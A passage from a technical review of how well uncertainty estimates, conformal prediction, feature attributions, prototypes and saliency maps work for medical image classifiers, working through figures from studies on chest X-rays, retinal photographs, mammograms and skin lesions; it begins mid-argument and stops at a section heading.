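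The problem is visible in the squared-error penalty. If *p* follows the distribution *Q* with mean *p̄*, and *y* is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\bigl[(p-y)^2\bigr] = (\bar p-y)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

Whatever the label, a narrower distribution with the same mean has a lower penalty. In the earlier example, 8 and 48 units of total evidence both gave a probability of 0.82. On a film with pneumonia, the penalty for that class is 0.046 with 8 units and 0.035 with 48, and multiplying the evidence by 100 would reduce it further. The network therefore minimizes the penalty by outputting unlimited evidence, even if it was trained on only ten cases.

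Developers counter this with an extra term that penalises narrow distributions. Bengs and colleagues show that if the term has too little weight, the network reports certainty from the start, and if it has too much, the network keeps reporting uncertainty however much data it gets. They illustrated this with simulated coin tosses, using an uncertainty scale from 0 (certainty about one value) to about 10 (complete uncertainty). With a weight of 0.00001, the uncertainty was already 0 after ten tosses. With a weight of 10, it was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses. A weight of 0.1 looked more sensible, with uncertainty falling from 7.4 to 1.6 as the tosses increased, but nothing in the data identifies 0.1 as the right weight. The theorems also leave open whether there is a range of weights between "too little" and "too much".

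Someone might hope to find a better penalty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that there seems to be none that rewards honesty about epistemic uncertainty in the way that proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities. Their definitions make it easy to see why. Suppose a network outputs *Q̂* when its actual belief is *Q*. For any penalty *L*, the expected value is

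$$\bar p\,L(\hat Q,1) + (1-\bar p)\,L(\hat Q,0)$$

which depends on *Q* only through its mean. A network that is sure the probability is 0.5 and one that thinks it is either 0.1 or 0.9 would expect the same penalty for every possible output. No penalty can therefore make honesty the only best choice for both. The label records whether this patient had pneumonia, and a single yes or no cannot reveal how well anyone knew the odds.

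These results do not count against ensembles or dropout, which derive uncertainty from several predictions instead of training a network to output it. An evidential network's uncertainty score might still be useful if it is higher on the films the network gets wrong. Only tests can show whether it is, and without them a clinician should not take a low score as reassurance. Bengs and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty depends on the assumptions built into the model, so a more flexible model has more of it on the same data.

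### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Ensembles usually express epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, the part of the total entropy that comes from disagreement between members. Several objections follow from the formula itself. For example, mutual information is only 0.28 bits when the members' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which seems to represent complete ignorance. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members output 0 and the other half output 1.

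Mutual information measures how much, on average, we would learn about the diagnosis by finding out which ensemble member is right. If every member puts all its probability on one diagnosis, identifying the right member settles the diagnosis. If the members spread their probability over several diagnoses, the diagnosis may remain uncertain even then.

Mutual information also treats equal gaps between members' probabilities differently. Two members at 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two at 0 and 0.2 have 0.11. This is also defensible, because a clinician may care more about whether pneumonia is impossible or has a 20% chance than about the difference between 40% and 60%. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) builds alternative measures from the family of penalties that includes the Brier score.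 With squared error in place of entropy, the disagreement term is the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.01 for both pairs.

If all members of an ensemble output 0.5 because none has seen a film like this one, the mutual information and the variance are both zero. Whichever measure it uses, the software then reports all the uncertainty as aleatoric, although more training data might remove it. High disagreement between members is therefore a reason to doubt a prediction, but an "aleatoric" label doesn't show that more data wouldn't help.

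### Attributions and what-if questions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of attribution methods, using a feature's score to infer how the prediction would respond to a small change in that feature can be no better than guessing. For example, if a bar chart from one of these methods gives a patient's fever a score of +0.4, a clinician cannot safely infer that the predicted risk would fall if the temperature were a little lower.

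The class contains every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Take two models that use only temperature, with a baseline of 37 °C:

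| | Risk at 37 °C | 38.5 °C | 39 °C | 39.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For a patient at 39 °C, completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in both models. Yet a slightly higher temperature raises the risk in model A and lowers it in model B. The attribution depends on the distant baseline, so it doesn't show how risk changes near the patient's temperature.

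The theorem generalises this. Choose any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in one feature, such as rising and falling. For any rule that tries to tell them apart from a complete and linear attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case over models. A rule with 90% sensitivity can therefore guarantee a specificity of at most 10%, and one could match that by ignoring the attribution and answering at random. The result needs two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of small changes, and the model must be free to take many shapes outside that range. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. Linear models are not, and there the attributions answer the question correctly.

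A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical behaviour. For one family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets, five of tables and three of small images. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images. The image test was harsh because it tested single pixels, whereas clinicians look at regions. None of the datasets consisted of patient records or scans.

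*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a related proof that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when a group of features is correlated. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. In the earlier model where fever and low oxygen raised the risk by 0.4 only when both were present, a group score could show that joint effect instead of dividing it between the two features.

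The 0.4 for fever is correct for its comparison, but a clinician cannot conclude from it that the model's output would fall if the temperature fell, or that a feature with a score of zero has no effect. The dependable way to find out is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough repeated runs will show whether a model responds to a watermark. In their example of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs give over 90% sensitivity without false alarms. That number allows for the worst case, and developers who suspect a particular hospital marker can start by covering it.

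### Important to the model, unrelated to the disease

An attribution can also be entirely right about the model and still mislead about the patient. Suppose pneumonia adds 1 unit of brightness to the lung on a film. Exposure also varies between films and adds an amount *N* to the whole image, whether or not the patient is ill. The lung then has brightness *D* + *N*, where *D* is 1 with pneumonia and 0 without, and an empty corner of the film has brightness *N*. The best model subtracts one from the other:

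$$F = \text{lung} - \text{corner} = (D+N) - N = D$$

This model is always right. Statisticians call the corner a suppressor, because it removes noise from another measurement while containing no information about the disease by itself. Measured against a healthy film with *N* = 0, the attributions are:

| Patient | Lung brightness | Corner brightness | Attribution to lung | Attribution to corner | Output |
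|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, *N* = 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | +1.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Healthy, *N* = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion all give these values, since the model is linear. The values are faithful, because changing the corner changes the output. But a radiologist might take the score on the corner as evidence of a shortcut and reject a perfect model. In the healthy patient, the map shows positive evidence over a normal lung, cancelled only by an equal negative score elsewhere. Grad-CAM's final step removes negative values, so a similar Grad-CAM map could show only the lung.

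A hospital marker is different because it predicts the label in the training data. The heatmap does not show which case applies, but developers can find out by checking whether the corner's brightness by itself is associated with pneumonia. A clinician who sees colour outside the lung should therefore ask for that check, and should not take colour inside the lung as proof of disease there.

### What ProtoPNet's theorem protects

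Chen and colleagues' theorem about projection specifies how far the prototypes may move and how wide the margin between the top two classes must be. Let each class have *m* prototypes, and let its score be the plain sum of their similarities to the film. Let *d* be the distance from a prototype to the nearest patch of the film. The theorem requires a number *δ* between 0 and 1 such that, for every prototype of the correct class,

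$$d \le \sqrt{1-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{shift} \le \bigl(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1\bigr)\,d$$

where the shift is how far projection moves the prototype. Prototypes of other classes have a similar limit, and each prototype's nearest patch must stay the same. The correct class's score then falls by at most *m* ln[(1 + *δ*)(2 − *δ*)], and no other score rises by more than that. If the gap between the top two scores is at least twice this amount, the prediction stands.

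These conditions are hard to meet. A prototype of the correct class can move by at most 41% of its distance from the film, so the closer the match, the less it may move. In the earlier example, the pneumonia prototype was 0.14 away from the matching patch and moved by 0.07, which is half that distance, so the theorem doesn't apply, although the prediction remained pneumonia. The gap between the scores must also be at least 1.39 times the number of prototypes in a class, or 13.9 with ten prototypes. Developers can compare the predictions before and after projection, which is more informative than the theorem.

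The theorem is about predictions, so a clinician can't infer from it that a matched patch will look like the prototype. That would follow only if patches with similar features always had similar pixels, and they don't. A film of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values, while a feature grid of 7 by 7 positions with 128 numbers each has 6,272, so different films can have identical features. Training encourages this, because a good classifier should treat two cases of pneumonia alike even if they look different. It may also treat a patch of pneumonia and a crossing of two ribs alike if both produce the features 0.8 and 0.3.

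Two patches that look the same to a radiologist may differ in faint scanner noise, and nothing in ordinary training prevents the network from computing very different numbers for them. When the screen shows a close match, the clinician can conclude only that the network computed similar numbers for the two patches. The radiologist has to look at both to judge whether they show the same sign of disease.

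## Tests of uncertainty estimates on medical data

The conformal guarantee applies only to patients from the same source as the calibration patients, and no theorem guarantees that a network's most uncertain predictions will be its wrong ones. Researchers can use stored images with known labels to test how well conformal prediction works on patients from other sources and whether uncertainty identifies errors. These tests don't require a clinician.

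### Calibration at home and at a new hospital

Calibration varies widely even between models that use data from the same patients. Hu and colleagues compared five ways of predicting tumour characteristics from microscope slides, gene activity or both. Two models that combined slides and gene activity had expected calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.07 on all four tasks. A model that used gene activity alone had errors between 0.12 and 0.20. In its worst case, it was right 39.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.204. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 60%.

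Using a network on new equipment or patients adds a further problem. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks. Four were medical: breast density on mammograms from different scanners, disease on chest X-rays, diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs, and tissue classification on slides with different staining. For each task, they measured calibration on images like those used in training and on images from elsewhere.

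Temperature scaling worked better on the new images when the calibration set also included unrelated photographs of textures, about one for every ten task images. The photographs probably help because no diagnosis fits them, which pushes the fitted temperature up and lowers the network's confidence on everything. That would also explain why the gain at the new site often came with worse calibration at the old one. If the network is right on 82% of films with a certain score at the old hospital and 68% at the new one, no single temperature can calibrate it for both.

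Two other measures helped more consistently. Networks that started from a foundation model, already trained on a very large collection of images, were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks, and combining the two approaches gave the best results overall. But the texture photographs often made the calibration of ensembles worse. A method that adjusts confidence by an image's distance from familiar images improved calibration substantially on mammograms, had little effect on chest X-rays, and worsened calibration on tissue slides with some calibrators.

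These comparisons show which methods are better, but a hospital still needs labelled images from its own scanner to estimate how large the remaining error will be there.

### Vision-language models

Some vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each possible diagnosis and choosing the closest match. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models, four general and four medical, on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They adapted the models with only 16 labelled images per class and compared seven ways of obtaining or correcting the models' confidence scores.

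They ranked the seven options by calibration error on familiar data and again on data from elsewhere. Across 30 comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.06, practically zero. None of the 30 showed significant agreement, but with only seven options, two rankings must match closely for their agreement to be significant, so the average is better evidence. It suggests that a developer who picks the best-calibrated option at one hospital has learned almost nothing about which will be best calibrated at the next.

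Calibration error also rose on the new data for most options. Medical pretraining usually helped, but MedCLIP, a medical model, was poorly calibrated on chest X-rays. High accuracy did not guarantee good calibration either. On retinal photographs, one adaptation method reached about 72% accuracy with a calibration error of about 11.5%, while three others with competitive accuracy had calibration errors between 3.5% and 4.8%.

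All of these scores concern a fixed list of diagnoses, so they don't show whether a language model's stated confidence in a free-text answer is calibrated. Gheiji and colleagues' test on textbook questions doesn't show this either, because it measured only how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Do the uncertain cases contain the errors?

Uncertainty estimates don't have to be calibrated to be useful for deciding which cases to defer. They can all be too high, as long as the wrong predictions tend to be the least certain. Leibig, Allken and colleagues ran an early large test in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017). They trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty, and tested the networks on 53,576 retinal photographs.

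In detecting mild or worse disease, the network was right on about 87% of images. Removing the most uncertain 20% raised this to at least 90%. Out of 1,000 images, the network would therefore make about 130 errors, with at most 80 of them among the 800 images that remain. The 200 removed images would contain at least 50 errors, compared with about 26 in 200 images chosen at random. The uncertainty estimate does find errors, but up to 62% of them stay among the predictions that nobody would review.

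Some of these confident errors may be due to wrong labels. Leibig and colleagues note that an easy image with a wrong label should produce this pattern, and that others had questioned the dataset's quality. Separating the network's mistakes from the graders' would require a second reading of the images.

The ordinary probability from a single pass was less useful. For mild disease, using it to remove up to about 30% of images improved the AUROC less than removing images at random. Leibig and colleagues attribute this to miscalibration, but temperature scaling could not have improved this result because it keeps the images in the same order here. The entropy of the averaged dropout prediction worked about as well as the standard deviation across passes, so much of the benefit may have come from averaging.

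The uncertainty also made clinical sense, as many of the uncertain images lay near the boundary between healthy and diseased. At one cut-off, nearly 20% of the uncertain images came from patients whose two eyes had different labels, compared with about 8% of the rest.

Unfamiliar images were harder to detect. Leibig and colleagues gave the networks 49,101 everyday photographs, and the dropout uncertainty for these overlapped with the uncertainty for real retinal images, many of which are hard to classify. Measuring how well a second network could reconstruct the first network's internal features clearly distinguished the photographs from the retinal images. A system that refers cases to a clinician based on dropout uncertainty alone might therefore give a diagnosis for an image it should not have received.

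### Deferral with a simulated reader

The test by Leibig and colleagues stops when the uncertain images leave the system. What patients gain depends on how well someone reads those images, and they are harder than average. In the example of 1,000 images, the network is right on at most 75% of the 200 that it defers. Taking the figures of 50 errors among the deferred images and 80 among the rest, the overall result would be:

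| Reader's accuracy on the 200 deferred images | Reader's errors | Total errors in 1,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 80 | 92.0% |
| 87% | 26 | 106 | 89.4% |
| 75% | 50 | 130 | 87.0% |

With equally good uncertainty estimates, a perfect reader raises accuracy by five points, while a reader who finds these images as hard as the network does adds nothing.

In a later simulation, reported in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), a network classified the mammograms on which it was confident, and the radiologists' original decisions were used for the rest. The network alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. On external data, the combination had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologists' and a specificity 1.0 point higher. The network classified 63% of those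 examinations.

CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in 2023, uses past cases to learn when to defer to clinicians. Each case includes the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome. CoDoC defers in the ranges of scores where the clinicians did better than the model, which may not be the middle ranges. In a simulation on British breast screening data, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

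Both simulations assume that radiologists would make the same decisions under the new arrangement. But the radiologists originally read the usual mix of mammograms, mostly from healthy women. If they read only the difficult ones, and knew that a network had left these undecided, they might recall more women or tire sooner. The simulations reuse recorded decisions, so they can't measure either effect.

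### What a rescued diagnosis is worth

Conformal prediction allows for errors by listing alternatives. In the cancer study by Hu and colleagues, which used a 90% target, the list contained the true label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. They call this a "meaningful safety net".

How useful a list is when the first choice is wrong depends on its length. The wrong label takes up one place, so only the remaining places can hold the true label. If the software filled those places at random, the chance of including the true label would be the average number of remaining places divided by the number of remaining labels. For the breast cancer subtype, where the lists average two of the four labels, that is one place divided by three labels, or about 33%.

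| Task | Average list | True label on the list when the first choice was wrong | Expected if the other places were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, genetic marker | 1.99 of 3 | 75.7% | 49% |
| Breast cancer, subtype | 2.00 of 4 | 72.6% | 33% |
| Lung cancer, biopsy site | 2.55 of 3 | 87.3% | 78% |
| Lung cancer, tumour site | 2.51 of 3 | 84.8% | 75% |

The chance figures are probably too low, since lists tend to be longer for the cases a model gets wrong. The breast cancer lists clearly contain information beyond chance. The lung cancer rescue rates look better but exceed chance by only about ten points. Fewer than 4% of the lung lists named a single site, and most of the rest gave a clinician little information. The lung labels were also locations such as "upper lobe", not diagnoses.

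The rescue rate also follows from two figures that the study reports separately. If every list includes the model's first choice,

$$\text{rescue rate} = \frac{\text{coverage}-\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

At 90% coverage, a model that is right 45% of the time must have a rescue rate of 82%, while one that is right 80% of the time has a rate of only 50%. A high rescue rate is therefore mostly evidence that the developers reached their coverage target with an inaccurate model, so a buyer should ask for accuracy and list length instead.

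Lists can still be useful for individual patients. In one of Hu's examples, the model gave a probability of 0.368 to one breast cancer subtype and 0.364 to the true one. The choice between them affects which drug a patient can receive. A list with both subtypes would give a clinician reason to order further tests, while showing only the first choice would hide how close the two were. Showing both probabilities would also reveal this.

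### Coverage at another clinic

Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, tested whether the guarantee holds for patients from a different clinic. They trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 on 2,930 photographs from an Indian eye hospital, calibrated the lists on 366 more, and tested them on 366 from the same source and 455 from IDRiD, a collection from another Indian clinic.

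They compared the standard conformal score, one minus the probability of the true grade, with other scoring rules. The adaptive score adds up the probabilities from the most likely grade downwards until it reaches the true one. The ordinal score also starts at the most likely grade, but adds only neighbouring grades, so a list can't contain grades 1 and 3 without 2. For one network with a 90% target, the results were:

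| Score | Coverage at the original hospital | Coverage on IDRiD | Coverage of severe disease (grade 3) on IDRiD | Average list on IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.4 of 5 |
| Adaptive | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.6 of 5 |
| Ordinal | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.9 of 5 |

Every score met the coverage target on data from the original source and missed it on IDRiD. With the standard score, the list of possible grades left out the correct one for about seven in ten patients with severe disease. A second network had higher overall coverage on IDRiD, between 68% and 86%, but its coverage of severe disease was only 45% with the standard score.

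The ordinal score helps with grade 3 partly because any list that runs from grade 2 to grade 4 must include it. Grade 4 is at the end of the scale, so it gets no such benefit. Its coverage was 68.8% with the ordinal score and 70.6% with the adaptive one.

Raising the target restores little of the lost coverage. On Messidor-2, a third collection with 1,744 photographs, coverage with the adaptive score was 63% at a 90% target and 71% at a 95% target. Coverage also varied between networks that differed only in their random training runs, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The calibration error didn't consistently rise on the new data, so a hospital that monitored only that figure might have missed the loss of coverage.

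In the earlier work by Leibig and colleagues, removing uncertain images still worked on the related Messidor collection, where removing 20% of images raised the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.956. The two results are compatible because their networks had about ten times as many training images, and because removing the least certain fifth requires only that the order of the images by uncertainty stays the same on the new data. A conformal threshold is a fixed number, so it fails if all the scores shift, even if their order doesn't change.

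### Skin tone, sex, age and rare disease

Coverage can also drop within one hospital for patients who were rare in the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) used Fitzpatrick 17k, a dataset of skin photographs with 114 conditions and far fewer images of dark skin than of light skin. Standard conformal lists of diagnoses had unequal coverage across six skin types. A method that adapts the threshold to each image narrowed the gap and raised coverage for the worst-covered group. It doesn't need skin-type labels, which many hospitals don't record, but a hospital would need them to verify the improvement.

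Missing records limit checks by age and sex in the same way. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model** (2025) tested 80% lists for skin lesions and reported results by age, sex and body site for one dataset, where some body sites were harder than others. Its second dataset records none of the three, so the same comparison is impossible there.

Calibrating each group separately would restore the guarantee for that group, but rare groups have few cases to calibrate on. If the 366 calibration photographs in Hasan's study had the same mix as the training set, only about 19 showed severe disease. With that few, about one calibration in twelve would give coverage below 80%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that a hospital may need to calibrate for every combination of disease, sex and skin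 colour, which leaves even fewer cases in each.

### Certifying that severe errors are rare

Coverage weights all mistakes equally, and even a list that contains the true diagnosis can lead to a bad decision. For example, a melanoma patient whose list is "melanoma or harmless mole" is still in danger if the system recommends a routine follow-up. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, therefore measured how often patients with a severe condition got a harmful recommendation like this one.

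One method chooses a list and a recommendation together, and adds a penalty for harmful recommendations when the network assigns a high probability to a severe disease. On chest X-rays from the COVID-19 period, this reduced the error rate among severe cases from 4.68% to 0.54%, averaged over ten calibrations. It also made the recommendations more cautious, and the average loss, on a scale that combines unnecessary care with missed disease, rose from 0.39 to 1.18. Always choosing the safest action would have given a loss of 2.94.

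A low observed rate isn't yet evidence of a low true rate, so Li and Yu tested on separate cases whether the data could support a limit of 5%, 2% or 1%. They compared many versions of the method and several patient groups, and divided a total 5% risk of a false claim among all the tests. This makes each test much stricter than a single one. The smallest number of severe cases that could pass, even without a single error, was:

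| Dataset | Severe cases available | Needed for 5% | Needed for 2% | Needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 366 | 242 | 614 | 1,233 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 199 | 505 | 1,015 |
| Retinal photographs | 65 | 180 | 457 | 918 |

With the maximum error rate set at 5%, the claims for all severe cases together passed for COVID-19 and skin lesions. The separate claim for melanoma also passed, with 302 cases and an upper limit of 4.88% on the error rate. The claim for squamous-cell carcinoma, a less common skin cancer, failed because the upper limit was 21.6%, although the system made no errors on the 42 cases. The main obstacle is the small number of patients, since 42 error-free cases would give a limit of 6.9% even if this were the only claim tested and no correction were needed.

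No claim could have passed at the 1% limit, because every dataset had too few severe cases. The retinal system made no errors on its 65 severe cases, but 65 cases are too few to support a limit below 13.2%. Choosing one version of the method in advance would have reduced the number of cases needed for COVID-19 from 1,233 to 459, but only 366 were available. A failed claim therefore doesn't show that the system is dangerous, and a hospital could respond by collecting additional severe cases.

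The claims that passed have limits. Even with a certificate at 5%, up to one severe patient in twenty could receive a harmful recommendation, and the certificate applies only to a similar mix of patients. The lists were also long, averaging 6.2 of 8 labels for skin lesions and 4.4 of 5 for retinal photographs, so a clinician would learn little about the diagnosis from them even when the recommendation was safe.

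The recommendations also depend on the penalty that developers assign to each mistake. When Li and Yu halved the penalty for harmful actions for COVID-19, the error rate among severe cases rose from 0.54% to 3.05%. When they added the option of referring patients to a human and assumed that referral does no harm, the average penalty fell from 1.08 to between 0.28 and 0.40. But the system referred every patient when the penalty for a referral was lowest.

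## Tests of heatmaps and prototypes on medical data

Uncertainty estimates are comparatively easy to test because every test film has a label to check the prediction against. Heatmaps and prototypes are harder to test because no medical dataset records which pixels a network relied on or which old film it should have matched. Researchers therefore test them indirectly, by damaging the network to see whether its maps change, comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines or with each other, or creating artificial images for which they know the right answer.

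### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that explains a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained another network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training images but learns nothing about how images relate to labels, so its maps should not resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels.

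Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test on photographs and on small pictures of digits and clothing, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient map but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Its maps hardly changed as the researchers destroyed the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a network. On a chest film, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the border of any dense patch, so a radiologist could easily mistake such a map for an explanation.

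Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but their magnitudes still traced the bird in the photograph. Each attribution includes the pixel's difference from the baseline as a factor, so the image stays visible whatever the network has learned. A display that drops the signs would hide most of the difference between a trained network and a randomized one.

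Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the weight test because of the images used rather than a fault in the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. If an untrained network also responds mostly to the digit, the maps before and after randomisation will look alike, and neither is wrong. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. With both guided backpropagation and plain gradients, maps from an untrained network covered both photographs, while maps from the trained network covered the relevant one. They present example maps rather than scores, but these show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. They conclude that the test is too weak to choose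 between the two methods, since both pass it on suitable images.

Two medical studies have added to the confusion. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on chest films with a collapsed lung or pneumonia. A method passed if randomising the weights made its map less like the original than the maps of two different films are like each other, on average. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, tested nine methods on networks that detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. They compared the maps region by region instead of pixel by pixel. Guided backpropagation fared differently each time:

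| Study | Images | What the researchers changed | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Photographs, digits, clothing | Weights | Failed |
| Yona and Greenfeld | Altered digits, paired photographs | Weights | Passed |
| Arun and colleagues | Chest films | Weights | Passed |
| Sigut and colleagues | Retinal photographs | Weights | Passed |
| Sigut and colleagues | Retinal photographs | Half of the training labels | Failed |

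Plain gradients, which passed in 2018, failed on the films with a collapsed lung and passed on those with pneumonia. The result evidently depends on the images, the measure of similarity and the cut-off, so a published pass or fail for "Grad-CAM" or "gradients" is weak evidence about a particular product. The test takes little enough computation for developers to run it on their own network. Passing is still a low bar, because a map can depend on the network's weights and misrepresent them.

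### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Most tests of heatmaps on medical data measure localisation, the overlap between a heatmap and the area an expert marks as diseased. Arun and colleagues treated each heatmap as classifying every pixel as diseased or not. Precision is the share of coloured pixels that lie inside the expert's mark, and recall is the share of the mark that is coloured. Both depend on how bright a pixel must be to count as coloured, so Arun and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cut-offs and is 1 for a perfect map.

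They also included two comparisons that many studies leave out. One was a network trained directly on the experts' marks. The other was the average of all the marks in the training and validation data, a single picture used for every patient.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average of the experts' marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
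| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but colours whole regions, did significantly better than the fixed picture. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the fixed picture on films showing a collapsed lung. A red patch where pneumonia usually appears is therefore weak evidence that the map reflects anything specific to the patient.

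XRAI also failed the weight test on both datasets, so the maps that matched the experts best were among those that depended least on what the network had learned. SmoothGrad maps located pneumonia better when they came from a network with random weights than when they came from the trained one, so good localisation can evidently come from the image alone. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network specifically to locate disease when that is the goal. This seems right, although such a network needs films with the disease marked, and its boxes don't explain the output of a separate classifier.

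In 2022 Saporta and co-authors published CheXlocalize, a benchmark in which radiologists outlined ten findings on chest films. According to Sigut and colleagues, Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods tested on it, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. The usual score is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the heatmap's brightest pixel falls inside the outline.

In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) report that their network had the highest hit rates of the methods they compared on this benchmark. The network cuts the film into 64 squares, scores each square separately, and averages the scores. A map of these scores shows exactly what the network averaged, so no attribution method is needed. On the 668 test films, the network was about as accurate for the ten findings as an ordinary network with the same base (AUROC 0.907 against 0.908).

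| Finding | Radiologist | Grad-CAM on the ordinary network | MedicalPatchNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.464 |
| Fluid in the lung tissue | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.540 |
| Collapsed lung | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.498 |
| Tubes and other devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.409 |
| Mean of all ten findings | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.471 |

These figures are for a version that multiplies each square's score by the predicted probability. The version without this step had a slightly higher mean, 0.485, but its lead over Grad-CAM came largely from two findings that are rare in the test set, collapsed lungs (about 10) and lung lesions (about 14). The ranking also depends on how the heatmaps are scored, since a variant of Grad-CAM overlapped more with the outlines than MedicalPatchNet did for findings that the network detected correctly.

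For consolidation, the kind of opacity that pneumonia produces, the radiologist hit the reference outline only 51% of the time, about as often as the heatmaps, so these scores are better judged against the radiologist's than against a perfect 1. MedicalPatchNet located large areas of fluid around the lung more often than small ones, with a hit rate of 0.788 when the outline was larger than the median and 0.345 when it was smaller. Its small squares also made it worse at detecting pneumonia, which isn't among the ten outlined findings. The AUROC was 0.815 with the small squares and 0.906 with squares four times as wide, presumably because pneumonia is hard to recognise from one small piece of lung.

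### A bad map or the wrong evidence

When a heatmap's brightest spot misses the disease, the heatmap may be unfaithful, or it may faithfully show that the network relied on a shortcut. An unfaithful map can even score higher on localisation. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every X-ray with a fracture carries the marker "R" and every other X-ray carries "L". If a network uses only the marker, a faithful heatmap has a hit rate of zero, while a method that colours bones at random sometimes hits a fracture.

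A heatmap can also differ from a radiologist's outline for a harmless reason. A radiologist asked to mark an enlarged heart outlines the whole organ, but a network may need only the left and right edges to judge its width. A map that coloured those edges would be faithful to the network and medically sensible, but it would overlap poorly with the outline.

MedicalPatchNet gives some idea of how much of the problem lies with the networks. Its scores for each square add up to the prediction, apart from a fixed scaling, so its map is very unlikely to be wrong about which squares counted. The map still missed the radiologist's outline in about half of the cases. Some of these misses come from the coarse squares, each an eighth of the film wide, and from averaging over shifted copies, which smooths the map. The rest must occur because the network's strongest evidence lies outside the area a radiologist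 would mark.

When a heatmap for an ordinary network highlights a marker on the image, either the network relies on the marker or the map is wrong. A developer can find out which by covering parts of the image and running the network again. If the probability of pneumonia stays at 0.82 with the opacity covered but falls with the marker covered, the network relies on the marker. If the probability falls with the opacity covered but stays at 0.82 with the marker covered, the map is wrong.

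### Agreement between methods and between networks

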